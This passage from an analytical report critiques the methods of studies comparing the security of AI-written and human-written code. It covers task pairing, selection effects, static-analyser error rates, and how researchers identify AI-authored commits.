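People do worst per risky call, the models do more than three times as badly as people per file, and the two differ little per line. The results vary by measure because the models' files were longer, averaging between 71 and 96 lines, while the human files averaged about 27.

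Much of that extra length probably comes from the instructions. The researchers told the models to answer with "a complete C program that runs without issues". People answering the same question on Stack Overflow had no such instruction, and an answer there is often just the few lines that solve the problem. A complete program also has to read input, reserve memory and print results, and each of these steps can introduce a risky call.

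The study has two advantages over the larger one. Its models are newer, and the researchers chose questions posted after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. But ChatGPT was in wide use by then, so the human baseline is less certain because some of the accepted answers may contain AI-written code. CodeSearchNet dates from 2019, before Copilot existed, so humans wrote its code, but the models may well have seen that code in training.

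Improta and colleagues acknowledge that risk but argue that it would shrink the difference between the two versions, because a model that remembered the original function would reproduce something close to it. That is a reasonable defense of the differences they did find, but it also means that the true gaps could be larger than the measured ones.

### What pairing does and does not control

Improta and colleagues make the strong claim that in paired samples "any observed difference is attributable to authorship" and not to the choice of tasks or the habits of a project.

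Pairing does remove the kind of work as a confounder, because each task appears once on either side.

But the programmer also had more information than the model. The programmer knew the project, including its other functions, its users and what earlier code had already checked, while the model had only a docstring and a signature. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, criticise the 2025 version of the study for this, saying that the models arguably started with a different task from the people.

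An invented example shows how this could affect the count. Both functions below restart a service on a server.

```python
# Human version, which uses the project's own helper
def restart(self, name):
    return self.run_command("restart", name)

# Model version, written without sight of the helper
def restart(self, name):
    os.system("service " + name + " restart")
```

The model's version pastes a name into a system command, which allows command injection if an untrusted user can choose the name. The human version has no visible flaw, but its safety depends on `run_command`, which is defined elsewhere in the project. Semgrep examined each function on its own, so a flaw in `run_command` would count at most once, however many functions call it. In the Python data, command injection accounts for 13,419 findings in gpt-3.5-turbo's code and 2,243 in human code. Some of that sixfold gap may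 come from human code calling helpers defined elsewhere, and some from the model writing less secure code, but the published counts don't show how much each contributes.

Pairing the functions holds the task description constant but does not control for project conventions. The human function follows its project's conventions, and the model's version cannot, because the model was not given them.

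Other people may also have reviewed and corrected the human-written function many times before it entered CodeSearchNet, which is weighted towards popular projects, while the model's version is a first draft. The study therefore compares published human code with unedited model code written from a short description. That comparison is still informative for someone who pastes a description into a chatbot and uses the result unchanged, but it is less informative about an agent that reads the project before writing code.

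Giving people and models the same instructions isn't enough for a fair comparison either. Egli and Balebako describe a study by Licorish and colleagues in which the human and the models received identical prompts for 72 tasks. One person wrote all the human solutions, so any difference from the models' code could be specific to that person.

Pairs could also show on how many tasks Semgrep flagged only the human version, only the model's version, or both. The published security tables give only a total for each author. In Python, people and Qwen2.5-Coder each had about 16,000 flagged functions. If these were largely for the same tasks, the risk would seem to come from the task. If not, people and the model would be making different mistakes, and each might catch the other's.

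### The same bug with the project in view

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), in *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, dealt with part of the missing-context problem. They used SWE-bench, a collection of more than 20,000 reported problems in Python projects, each paired with the developers' fix. They gave Meta's Llama 3.3 the problem report and the exact files that the developers had changed, and asked for new versions of those files. They counted a new flaw only if at least two of three analysers flagged the same file and one author then confirmed the flaw by hand.

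Llama 3.3 introduced 135 confirmed flaws, and the developers introduced 12. In one case from the quantum computing library Qiskit, the developers cleaned the user's string, while Llama's version ran the string as Python code. Missing context is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between old models and people, at least on this kind of work.

The size of the gap is less certain. Before the filtering, the analysers reported almost as many new findings for the developers (1,398) as for Llama (1,440), so the elevenfold difference depends heavily on which findings the filtering kept. The developers' changes were also the final versions, after any review, while nobody had reviewed the model's. Sajadi and colleagues left review out on purpose to measure the model alone. That makes sense for the model, but the developers' code still benefits from any review it received.

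On a smaller set of 2,294 problems, the newer GPT-5.4 nano introduced 3 confirmed flaws, compared with 9 for Llama 3.3 and 2 for the developers. These counts are too low for the one-flaw difference between GPT-5.4 nano and the developers to be meaningful.

The researchers also examined the changes four AI agents made for the same 2,294 problems. AutoCodeRover introduced 3 flaws, HoneyComb 2, SWE-agent 4 and OpenHands 44. But 35 of OpenHands' flaws came from three problems, and its change for one of those was more than 500,000 lines long. The number of problems in which an agent introduced flaws ranged from 2 to 11, compared with 2 for the developers.

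As with the C functions, the agents' changes and the developers' changes did not always do the same job. The agents resolved only 22% to 34% of the problems. The developers' changes resolved all of them, because SWE-bench includes only problems that developers had resolved.

### Tasks that settle the result in advance

That last detail is an example of a selection effect, and in some studies it determines the result. Suppose an equally skilled person and model each fail on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and their failures are unrelated. If a researcher uses only the 100 tasks the person failed, the failure rate is 100% for the person and about 10% for the model. On the 900 tasks the person completed successfully, the rates are 0% for the person and about 10% for the model. On the 100 tasks the model failed, they are about 10% for the person and 100% for the model. Some published comparisons resemble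 each of these cases.

Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, tested an early version of Copilot on tasks that people had failed. They collected 153 places in C and C++ projects where a programmer had written a vulnerability that later received a CVE, deleted the vulnerable lines and everything after them, and had Copilot continue from there. Copilot wrote the same vulnerability in 51 cases and the programmer's later fix in 39. In the other 63, its code matched neither.

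Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers. But the human failure rate was 100% by design, so Copilot could not have done worse. They also did not look for other vulnerabilities, and they acknowledge that they know little about the security of the 63 unmatched cases. Of the 90 matched cases, 57% were vulnerable.

Their data are better suited to showing which mistakes Copilot repeats. When a programmer had forgotten to check an input, for example, every Copilot answer that matched either the vulnerable or the fixed version also left out the check. Copilot produced the fix more often for recent vulnerabilities, with 41% fixed among those published in 2019 compared with 16% among those from 2017.

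HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks from OpenAI, has the reverse problem. Jamil, Abid and Shamail (2025) compared its human solutions with code from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, using tests for correctness and several measures of quality, including warnings from a security analyser. Qt's *Code Quality*, an article from a company that sells software development tools, notes that the human solutions pass every test by definition, since they would not otherwise be in the benchmark. GPT-4 failed on 21 of the 164 tasks even with the most detailed prompt, which is 12.8%, not the roughly 18% that Qt gives. The human failure rate of zero does not measure how often programmers get such tasks wrong at the first attempt.

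Jamil, Abid and Shamail measured quality only on the functions that the model got right, which excluded the tasks that were hardest for it. The tasks are also short, self-contained exercises like those used in job interviews, which give a programmer few chances to mishandle untrusted input.

Improta and colleagues built the benchmark CQBench from tasks in their own data on which models had failed. A task qualified only if at least two of their three models had each written code with three or more findings, with at least one type of finding in common. To exclude near-empty answers, they required each of those models' versions to reach at least a tenth of the human function's length or of a related measure of its content. This left 27,346 tasks. The human version had to be valid and more than trivial, but did not have to contain any findings.

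The models used to select these tasks are bound to look bad on them. Improta and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against applying CQBench's failure rates to code in general. They intend CQBench as a stress test for new models.

### Claude Opus 4.8 on the hard tasks

In the stress test, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, wrote one answer to each of 600 CQBench tasks (200 per language) without added instructions. Semgrep reported a security finding in 30.2% of the model's functions and 22.7% of the human-written ones. The table gives the rates for each language.

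| | Any finding: human | Any finding: Claude | High severity: human | High severity: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 15.5% | 28.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Java | 12.5% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| C | 40.0% | 46.5% | 15.0% | 14.0% |

The difference is clearest in Python, where it is statistically significant for both measures. In C, the gap in findings of any kind has borderline significance, and in Java it could easily be due to chance. Command injection contributed a good deal to the Python gap, with 26 findings in Claude's code and 8 in code written by people.

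Claude differed from the older models in two other ways. The models in the main study wrote code half as long as the human code, but Claude's functions averaged 99% of the human length in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C, so the choice between counting per function and counting per line matters much less. Claude's code also had about as many general defects as the human code, 933 against 947.

The 30.2% and 22.7% still don't show how Claude compares with people on ordinary functions. Claude's code wasn't used to choose the tasks, so the test is fairer to Claude than to the three models whose code was. But language models learn from similar public code and tend to make similar mistakes, so if two or three of them produced flawed code for a task, another is likely to do so too. On 62.8% of the tasks, Claude's code had a defect or security finding of the same type for which the task had been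 selected. This supports Improta and colleagues' conclusion that the risks they found are not confined to older models, but it also suggests that the selection still put Claude at a disadvantage.

The selected tasks were harder for people too. For Python, the share of human functions with a security finding was about three times as high on these tasks as in the full collection. For Java and C, it was more than four times as high. Some tasks involve more dangerous operations, whoever writes the code. It is unknown how much of Claude's surplus would remain on unselected tasks.

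A random sample of the original 787,562 functions would answer that question, but it would need more than 200 Python functions. At the human rate of 5.55%, only about 11 of 200 would have a finding, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

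## How far can static analysers be trusted to measure the difference?

Semgrep flagged 30.2% of Claude's functions and 22.7% of the human-written ones, but a warning is not a confirmed flaw. Most research on AI-written code relies on static analysers like Semgrep. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) reviewed nine papers on secure code generation published in leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight used a static analyser, and in four of those eight, no person inspected the code.

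A static analyser can warn about harmless code (a false positive) or miss a real flaw (a false negative). Whether these errors spoil a comparison of human-written and AI-written code depends largely on whether they are equally common in both.

### Patterns and data flow

The simplest rules match the shape of the code. The analyser breaks a program into its parts, and a rule describes a combination to look for, such as a call that runs a system command. Both of these pieces of Python look up the address of another computer:

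```python
# Harmless: the lookup program receives host as one piece of text
subprocess.run(["nslookup", host])

# Dangerous: a shell interprets the whole line
command = "nslookup " + host
os.system(command)
```

If a visitor enters `example.com; rm -r data` as the host, the first version looks for a computer with that entire name and finds none. The second passes the line to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, which looks up example.com and then deletes the folder `data`. A rule that warns about every `subprocess` call flags the first version, which is a false positive. The second version joins the text one line before calling `os.system`, so a rule that warns only about text joined inside the brackets of that call misses it, a false negative.

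Data-flow tracking can avoid both mistakes. A data-flow rule lists the sources where outside text enters the program, the sinks where it could do harm, and the sanitisers that make it safe. The analyser follows each value and warns if it can get from a source to a sink without passing through a sanitiser. CodeQL works this way, Semgrep combines pattern matching with some tracking, and Bandit, an analyser for Python, mostly matches patterns. Sajadi and colleagues point out that tracking still works when variable names and intermediate steps differ, whether a model or a developer wrote the code.

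But the analyser does not run the program, so it has to estimate which routes are possible. If it allows too many, it warns about routes the program never takes, or about text that the project's own cleaning function has already made safe. It can also allow too few and lose track of a value that passes through an unfamiliar library or a file the researchers did not supply. It may miss flaws that depend on exact values or on events while the program runs. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports a case in which CodeQL gave no warning about C code that allocated memory and used it without checking that the allocation had succeeded.

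A function cut out of its project is especially hard to assess because it often contains no source, only parameters, and nothing in it shows whether an attacker controls them. When Sajadi and colleagues checked warnings by hand, they assumed that an attacker could always control the parameters.

### Error rates measured on AI-written code

To measure an analyser's errors, researchers must establish the right answers without using it. Firouzi and Ghafari did this for 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o wrote for 108 tasks and revised after critiquing its own drafts. One reviewer checked every program for the weakness its task was designed to test, and a second checked one program per task. They found the weakness in 39% of the programs.

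The table compares two analysers against these labels. Sensitivity is the share of flawed programs that an analyser flags, the false-positive rate is the share of harmless programs that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged programs that are flawed. Firouzi and Ghafari do not report the false-positive rates, but these can be calculated from the other figures.

| | CodeQL | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|
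| Programs flagged | 20% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 34% | 54% |
| False-positive rate | 11% | 32% |
| Precision | 67% | 52% |

Semgrep's total of 40% is almost exactly right only because its two kinds of error nearly offset each other. It missed about 194 of the 421 flawed programs and flagged about 210 of the 659 harmless ones. Using both tools helps only a little, since together they still missed 42% of the flawed programs.

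The paper also reports that Semgrep agreed with the reviewers on 65% of programs and CodeQL on 61%. But its precision and sensitivity figures imply about 63% for Semgrep and 68% for CodeQL, which would make CodeQL more accurate.

Other checks give very different results:

- In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, CodeQL agreed with manual inspection on 37 of 40 programs, with 95% precision and 90.5% sensitivity.
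- *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) reports 82% precision for CodeQL and 74% for Semgrep on AI-generated projects, with no figure for missed flaws.
- Cankurt (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Security Study 2026*, ran five analysers on 534 programs from six models and confirmed only 175 of 1,173 findings, a precision of 15%.

Much of this spread comes from differences in the rules used and in what counts as a correct finding. The 95% figure comes from 41 CodeQL rules, including 12 that researchers had written for the benchmark's own scenarios. Cankurt used the default rules and accepted a finding only if an attacker could exploit the code in a realistic setting, counting borderline cases as false. The findings he rejected included `subprocess` calls like the harmless one above, sound encryption flagged as weak, and placeholder passwords.

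The 90.5% sensitivity also depends on the sample, which had equal numbers of flagged and unflagged programs. The researchers found real flaws in 19 of the 20 flagged programs and 2 of the 20 unflagged ones, and 19/21 is 90.5%. If CodeQL flagged only 200 of every 1,000 programs, the same proportions would give 190 detected flaws and 80 missed ones, a sensitivity of about 70%.

Missed flaws get less attention than false alarms, because finding them means reading code that produced no warning. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested whether naming an industry in the prompt, such as nuclear power, changed the security of Python code from six models. Bandit and Semgrep flagged 515 of the 4,152 programs, but they flagged none for six of the nine weaknesses under test. The researchers read 90 programs from those six categories and found the weakness in 24, including 14 of the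 15 they read from the cross-site scripting task.

They describe the result as a false-negative rate of 26.7%, but that figure is the share of unflagged programs that had a flaw. The tools' actual false-negative rate in those categories was 100%, because they had flagged nothing there. If the same share of all the programs in the six categories were flawed (24 out of 90), the tools missed about 740 flaws. If all 515 flagged programs were also truly flawed, the tools caught about 41% of the flaws, and roughly 30% of the programs were flawed, compared with the 12% flagged. These estimates are rough because they are based on a sample of 90.

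### What the errors do to a comparison

A simple formula connects the share of programs an analyser flags to the share that are truly flawed:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

The first part is the flawed programs that the tool catches, and the second is the harmless ones that it flags by mistake.

Suppose 10% of AI-written programs and 5% of human-written ones are flawed, and the analyser has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5% for both:

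- AI: 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 10.5%
- Human: 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 7.75%

The AI-written code has twice the flaw rate of the human-written code, but the observed ratio is only 1.35. Even when the analyser is equally error-prone on both kinds of code, its false positives add a similar amount to both measured rates, which shrinks the ratio between them.

Now suppose 5% of the programs are flawed in both groups and the sensitivity is still 60%, but the false-positive rate is 6% for AI-written code and 3% for human-written code:

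- AI: 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.06 = 8.7%
- Human: 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 5.85%

The observed ratio is now 1.49, although the two groups are equally secure. This is differential error, which can create, hide or reverse a gap.

With the error rates that Firouzi and Ghafari measured for Semgrep, true rates of 10% and 5% would produce observed rates of about 34% and 33%, so a twofold difference would almost disappear. Those error rates do not apply to ordinary code, because the tasks in that study were designed to elicit weaknesses and even the secure answers contained the kind of operation that triggers a warning. Semgrep flagged only 5.55% of the human Python functions in the study by Improta and colleagues, so its false-positive rate there could hardly have exceeded 6%.

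### Do the errors cancel out?

Improta and colleagues argue that false positives do not threaten their conclusions because they compare code authors only within one tool and one language. In their view, each rule's false-positive rate therefore applies equally to all authors and cancels out. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities* makes a similar argument for comparisons between models.

The formula partly supports this. If the tool has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate for both groups, the observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity − false-positive rate), so the group with more flaws still comes out worse as long as the tool flags flawed code more often than harmless code. But the observed difference is smaller than the true one, and the ratio is correct only if there are no false positives. With equal error rates, the published ratios would therefore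 understate the true ones.

The weaker assumption is that a rule has the same error rate on human-written and AI-written code. Semgrep treats a given line the same way whoever wrote it, but people and models write different lines. If a model habitually calls `subprocess` in its harmless form while developers use a helper from their own project, a rule that flags every `subprocess` call will produce false positives only in the model's code, so its false-positive rate per function will differ between the two groups.

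Improta and colleagues accept this exception for rules whose precision depends on an author's style, and give an example from their analysis of general defects. The analyser Pylint warns when Python code uses another class's attributes or methods if their names begin with an underscore, which by convention marks them as internal. Developers of large projects often do this deliberately. The warning accounted for 202,259 of the 429,247 defects in the human code but only about 7,000 of the 185,110 in the OpenAI model's code. Excluding it reduces the ratio of defects in the human code to those in the model's from 2.3 to about 1.3.

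A small difference in error rates could also explain some of the security results. Semgrep flagged 5.55% of the human Python functions and 8.02% of the OpenAI model's. If 5% were truly flawed on both sides and the sensitivity was 60%, false-positive rates of 2.7% and 5.3% would produce those figures. The Java gap between human code (3.00%) and DeepSeek-Coder's (19.56%) is harder to explain this way. With the same sensitivity and a true rate of 3% on both sides, the false-positive rates would have to be about 1% and 18%. That is still possible, because 62% of DeepSeek-Coder's Java findings concern sensitive information in logs and leftover debugging code, and how much harm those do depends on where the function runs.

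An analyser's sensitivity can also differ between AI-written and human-written code. Semgrep, for example, could not detect flaws in the project helpers that human functions call. If 10% of functions are flawed on both sides and there are no false positives, a sensitivity of 60% for the model's code and 40% for the human code would result in the analyser flagging 6% of the model's functions and 4% of the human ones.

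Sensitivity can also be unequal because some of the code has already been through the analyser. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, had four Claude models write Python programs and then repair them, and scored the results by the number of CodeQL and Bandit findings. The models reduced the findings by 42% with comments from a separate AI reviewer, and by 57% when they also received the CodeQL and Bandit findings. Some of the extra improvement is probably real, but the score also improves when a flaw is rewritten so that it no longer matches the rule, without being repaired. The flaws that remain in such code are largely those the tools cannot detect. The same applies to human code from projects that scan every change before accepting it.

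The study of bug fixes by Sajadi and colleagues is the best direct test of whether the analysers' errors cancel out. The analysers reported almost equal numbers of new findings for Llama 3.3 and the developers, but about 9% of the model's findings remained after filtering and manual review, compared with less than 1% of the developers'. The filtering also removed findings in test files and in files that only one analyser had flagged, so these percentages don't measure precision alone. Still, a comparison that assumed the errors cancelled out would have shown almost no difference between the two.

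Improta and colleagues looked at a random selection of findings from all authors and saw no systematic misfiring, but they acknowledge that this is not an estimate of precision. A correction needs separate figures for each group rather than one pooled estimate, because precision depends on how common real flaws are. In the first worked example above, the tool has the same error rates for both groups, yet its precision is 57% on the AI-written code and 39% on the human code. The error rates from Firouzi and Ghafari, *SecDrift*, Cankurt and the others come only from AI-written code, so nobody can use them to calculate how the tools' errors differ between the two groups.

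### One category can set the ratio

Adding up findings gives the most weight to the rules that produce the most warnings. In the Python data from Improta and colleagues, 13,157 of the 25,678 findings in human-written code are for CWE-754, a failure to check for unusual conditions. Only 1,539 of the 40,035 findings in the OpenAI model's code are for CWE-754. The next table shows how the ratio of findings changes without that category, or without command injection (CWE-78), the largest category in the OpenAI model's code.

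| Findings relative to human code | All | Without CWE-754 | Without CWE-78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | 1.56 | 3.07 | 1.14 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.56 | 3.15 | 1.24 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 1.33 | 2.08 | 1.15 |

Leaving out one category of about 45 moves the OpenAI model from 14% more findings than people to three times as many. There is a case for setting aside CWE-754, which accounts for almost all the human findings that Semgrep rates as merely informational, and for doubting the command injection findings, since Cankurt rejected many warnings of that type after reading the code. However, leaving out either category would not correct the comparison. The models have more findings than people in every column, so the direction is fairly robust, but a single figure such as 1.56 is more precise than the data justify.

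*SecDrift* has a smaller version of the same problem. Of its 515 flagged programs, 410 came from one task, loading saved data, for which the models tended to use Python's unsafe `pickle` module. Naming an industry in the prompt appeared to reduce the flagged share from 14.0% to 11.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran excluded the `pickle` task and one about file paths, the share was 2.2% without an industry named and 2.5% with one. They concluded that naming an industry had no general effect.

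### Code the analyser cannot read

Static analysers can leave broken code unflagged, so it gets counted as secure. This improved Qwen2.5-Coder's result in the C data from Improta and colleagues. Semgrep flagged 6.72% of Qwen's functions and 8.90% of the human-written ones, but 16.15% of Qwen's functions were empty or malformed, compared with 4.13% of the human-written ones.

Excluding the invalid functions raises the flagged shares to 8.0% for Qwen and 9.3% for people, assuming none of the invalid functions were flagged. Qwen's advantage then falls from 24% to 14%. But exclusion may not be enough, because the invalid functions are unlikely to be a random selection. For example, the 512-token limit cut off the longest answers, and longer functions have more room for flaws. If Semgrep had been able to analyse Qwen's 45,295 invalid functions and had flagged 13.5% of them, Qwen would have had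 as many flagged functions as people.

Parsing failures can be far more uneven than this. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, ran CodeQL on files from public GitHub projects that carried the name of an AI tool. CodeQL failed to parse 41 of the 69 TypeScript files attributed to GitHub Copilot but only 3 of the 1,485 attributed to ChatGPT. Any comparison of the two groups therefore leaves out more than half of the Copilot files but almost none of the ChatGPT files.

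Missing answers cause a similar problem. In *SecDrift*, DeepSeek R1 had the lowest flagged share, 1.8% against 11.6% to 16.1% for the other models, but it produced code for only 43% of the prompts. The researchers calculated its rate from those answers alone. That rate is comparable with the others only if DeepSeek R1 skipped prompts at random. If it mostly skipped prompts that tend to produce warnings, its rate is misleadingly low.

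### Experts, attacks and language models as judges

Expert reviewers can consider context that a rule ignores, but they are slow. Improta and colleagues had four versions of each of 787,562 functions. At two minutes per version, reading them all once would take about 105,000 hours. Full review is practical only for small studies such as *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026), in which the researchers inspected every snippet and wrote an extra script for weaknesses that CodeQL's default rules missed.

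Experts also disagree with each other. In *SecDrift*, the two reviewers gave the same verdict on 75 of 90 programs. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.62, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Many of the disputes concerned cryptography, such as whether a salted but fast password hash counts as a weakness. Firouzi and Ghafari report a kappa of 0.94, so agreement evidently depends on the tasks and on how clearly the reviewers define a flaw in advance. Reviewers who know which programs were written by people and which by models may also judge one group more harshly.

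Running an attack against the code avoids much of this argument. In their June 2026 review of the field, Patir and colleagues write that a static verdict is a property of the checker, whereas passing an exploit test is a property of the code. They warn that code with a clean static result can still contain a flaw that an attacker could use. Firouzi and Ghafari found an example in GPT-4o's code that neither CodeQL nor Semgrep warned about. A web application was supposed to redirect visitors only to addresses on example.com, and it checked each address against a pattern. The address `https://example.com@evil.com` can satisfy such a check, but browsers treat everything before the @ as a user name and go to evil.com.

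Exploit tests can also miss flaws, because passing one shows only that a particular attack fails, and a different attack might succeed. They also need a program that runs, which rules them out for most functions taken from their projects, and Patir and colleagues add that tests for whole applications are expensive and depend on the framework. Their errors are mostly missed flaws, so a successful attack is strong evidence that the code is flawed, while a failed one is weaker evidence that it is secure.

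Language models can review code much faster than experts and can consider more context than a fixed rule. Patir and colleagues used two small models, GPT-5-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge whether working programs contained the recommended defences against particular attacks, then compared the judgements with the results of the attacks. In 287 cases the models found an adequate defence but the attack succeeded. In one of these, the program checked that a value for a web header was valid text but not whether it contained line breaks, which let an attacker insert extra headers. In 1,100 other cases the models found no adequate defence but the attack failed. Some of those programs used a defence that was not on the recommended list, such as checking that a file's final location was inside the permitted folder.

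Some of the mismatches were the judges' mistakes. Measured against a human annotator on a sample of 100 items, the combined judges had a precision of 79.8% and a sensitivity of 88.8% in recognising recommended practices. Each model was less precise alone, at 69.0% for GPT-5-nano and 74.7% for Claude Haiku. Larger models would probably do better.

An AI reviewer may also miss the same kinds of flaws as the model that wrote the code. GPT-4o repeatedly presented the faulty redirect check as secure, and identified the problem only after Firouzi and Ghafari mentioned the risk of open redirects or of bypassing the pattern. A reviewer with that weakness would miss more flaws in AI-written code than in human code, making the AI-written code look safer than it is. A reviewer that treats the typical style of AI-written code as a warning sign would have the opposite bias. CodeRabbit's figures come from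 its own AI reviewer, and the direction of any such bias in them is unknown.

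## How do researchers know which code an AI wrote?

Improta and colleagues knew which functions came from a model because they had asked the models to write them. Researchers who study code in real projects have to infer who wrote it from traces that the developers and their tools left. If they infer wrongly, they put the code in the wrong group before an analyser checks it.

The people involved sometimes disagree about who wrote the code. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. None of its commits named an AI agent. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, in a comment that more than 240 users endorsed. The contributor said AI had only helped with autocompletion. A study that treats commits as human-written unless they name an AI agent would count all 8,770 lines as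 human code.

### Comments that name a tool

The simplest sign that an AI wrote a piece of code is a comment such as `# written with ChatGPT`. For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe searched GitHub in February 2024 for the words "by", "with", "use", "used", "using" and "from" followed by the name of an AI tool (ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot, Tabnine or Amazon CodeWhisperer). They found 82,413 candidate files but could use fewer than one in eleven.

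| Step | Files left |
|---|---|
| Search results | 82,413 |
| Remove duplicates and files that name several tools | 59,677 |
| Remove documents, web pages and data files | 17,062 |
| Remove tiny files and languages CodeQL does not support | 10,387 |
| Keep only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript | 7,703 |
| Keep only files that name the tool in a comment | 7,117 |

Nearly half of the files removed in the last step had matched because "from" was part of a command that imports a software package.

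CodeQL reported at least one weakness with a CWE number in 861 of the 7,117 files, or 12.1%. The share was 16% to 19% for Python (depending on the tool), about 9% for JavaScript, and 2.5% to 7% for TypeScript. The paper also gives an overall figure of 11.36%, which is the same 861 files divided by the 7,580 that CodeQL could parse. That total apparently still includes the files without a comment. The study had no human comparison group.

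This method misses any AI-written code that developers did not credit to an AI tool. Before Schreiber and Tippe restricted the files to three languages, ChatGPT accounted for 92% of them. This may be partly because someone who pastes in a whole answer is more likely to mention it than someone who accepts an autocomplete suggestion. Schreiber and Tippe warn that their sample may lean towards teaching material, less experienced developers or unusually well-documented projects.

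A comment also doesn't show where the AI-written part ends. Schreiber and Tippe assumed that the AI-written code began at the comment. The median distance from the comment to the first security finding was 43 lines and the average was 121, so a person may well have written some of the flawed code.

Some comments mention an AI tool that wrote none of the code. For example, a program that sends questions to ChatGPT may well have a comment about "using ChatGPT". In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such cases. They began with 44,616 files whose comments mentioned an AI tool. Fixed rules accepted phrases such as "generated by" if the surrounding words were about code, and GPT-5 mini judged many of the cases the rules could not settle. Fewer than half the files, 19,816, remained. Many of Schreiber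 and Tippe's files may therefore also mention a tool that did not write them.

Mao and colleagues checked samples of 100 files by hand. They confirmed that AI wrote 88 of the files accepted by the rules and 85 of those accepted by GPT-5 mini, so roughly one in seven files labelled as AI-written may be mislabelled.

The March 2026 version of the study matched each AI-written file with two human-written files of similar length from the same project and in the same language. CodeQL produced 12.81 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI-written code and 11.58 per 1,000 lines of human-written code. For high-severity security alerts, the rates were 0.93 for AI-written code and 0.46 for human-written code.

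The July 2026 revision used human-written files from before AI tools were available, and the overall result reversed. The AI-written code had 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines and the human-written code had 13.56, with about equal rates of high-risk alerts. The new baseline may not be the only reason for the reversal, since other results also changed. Comments made up 18% of both kinds of code in the first version, but the revision describes the AI-written code as more heavily commented.

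Both baselines have a weakness. Developers who credit ChatGPT in one file may well have used it in others without saying so, which makes the rest of their project a risky source of human code. Files from before AI tools avoid this problem, but human habits have changed since then. Horikawa and colleagues compared unsigned commits from 2020–21 with unsigned commits from 2025–26 in the same 1,224 projects. The newer ones had longer messages and changed more lines per file. Some of that difference may come from unlabelled AI use.

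### Accounts, trailers and configuration files

Coding agents often leave more regular traces than a comment. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) looked for four kinds of trace in World of Code, an archive of more than 180 million repositories, each holding a project's files and their history. They checked 495 of the matches by hand.

| Trace | Example | Correct matches |
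|---|---|---|
| The tool's own account | Claude's email address as the author | 100% |
| Text in the commit message | A co-author trailer, or "Generated with Claude Code" | 75% to 90.5% |
| A tag after the developer's name | "(aider)" | 79% to 87% |
| A configuration file | `CLAUDE.md`, which holds instructions for Claude | 92% |

Where the table gives a range, the lower figure is for the archive's October 2025 snapshot and the higher one for April 2026.

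Account names were the most reliable trace of AI authorship, but they identified the fewest commits. In the October 2025 snapshot, Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining account names with commit messages. Account names alone identified 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. A study that relied on account names alone would have treated the other commits, about 822,000, as human-written.

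Khosravani and Mockus checked only samples of commits and files that the detectors had already matched, so they could find false matches but not AI-written commits that all the methods missed. They say that the true detection rate is unknown and that their count of 850,157 is a lower bound.

Some popular tools leave almost no trace in commits. In the December 2024 snapshot, 92,276 projects had a configuration file for GitHub Copilot, but fewer than 0.5% of commits carried a sign of it. Cursor had configuration files in 28,909 projects but no identifiable commits. A configuration file shows that someone prepared a project for a tool, but not which lines the tool wrote or whether anyone used it. In the April 2026 snapshot, 63.6% of the projects with a Claude configuration file had at least one commit that Claude had signed.

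Many projects also squash pull requests when merging them, which combines each one's commits into a single commit and can drop the agent's name. Khosravani and Mockus compared their counts of identifiable commits with AIDev, a collection of pull requests by AI agents. OpenAI's Codex had 814,522 pull requests in AIDev but only 843 identifiable commits, while Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. Researchers who collect pull requests are therefore largely studying different tools from those who collect commits, even if both describe their subject as AI-written code.

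Co-author trailers also depend on settings. Horikawa and colleagues note that Claude Code users can replace the tool's signature with any text, and that Cursor users and administrators can switch its trailer off. In Visual Studio Code, the default for naming Copilot as a co-author changed in three consecutive releases. A sudden rise in signed commits may therefore reflect a new default rather than more AI use. GitGuardian's leak rate for Claude Code commits also depends on such labels.

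Searching for names also produces false matches, because Claude is also a person's name. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of agents in commits linked to published security advisories. Many of these commits fix the flaw that the advisory describes. They found matches for 498 advisories but discarded 29 because a person's name had been mistaken for an agent's. In 448 of the remaining 469, a commit named an agent. They kept these separate from the other 21, where the only evidence was a configuration or instruction file.

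### Guessing from the code or the commit

If a commit carries no trace of AI use, researchers can judge only by its content. They can train a classifier on examples of human-written and AI-written code. It uses features such as naming, layout and how predictable each word is to a language model, since models tend to write predictable code. *AI Code in the Wild*, for instance, uses a trained detector to label code in large projects.

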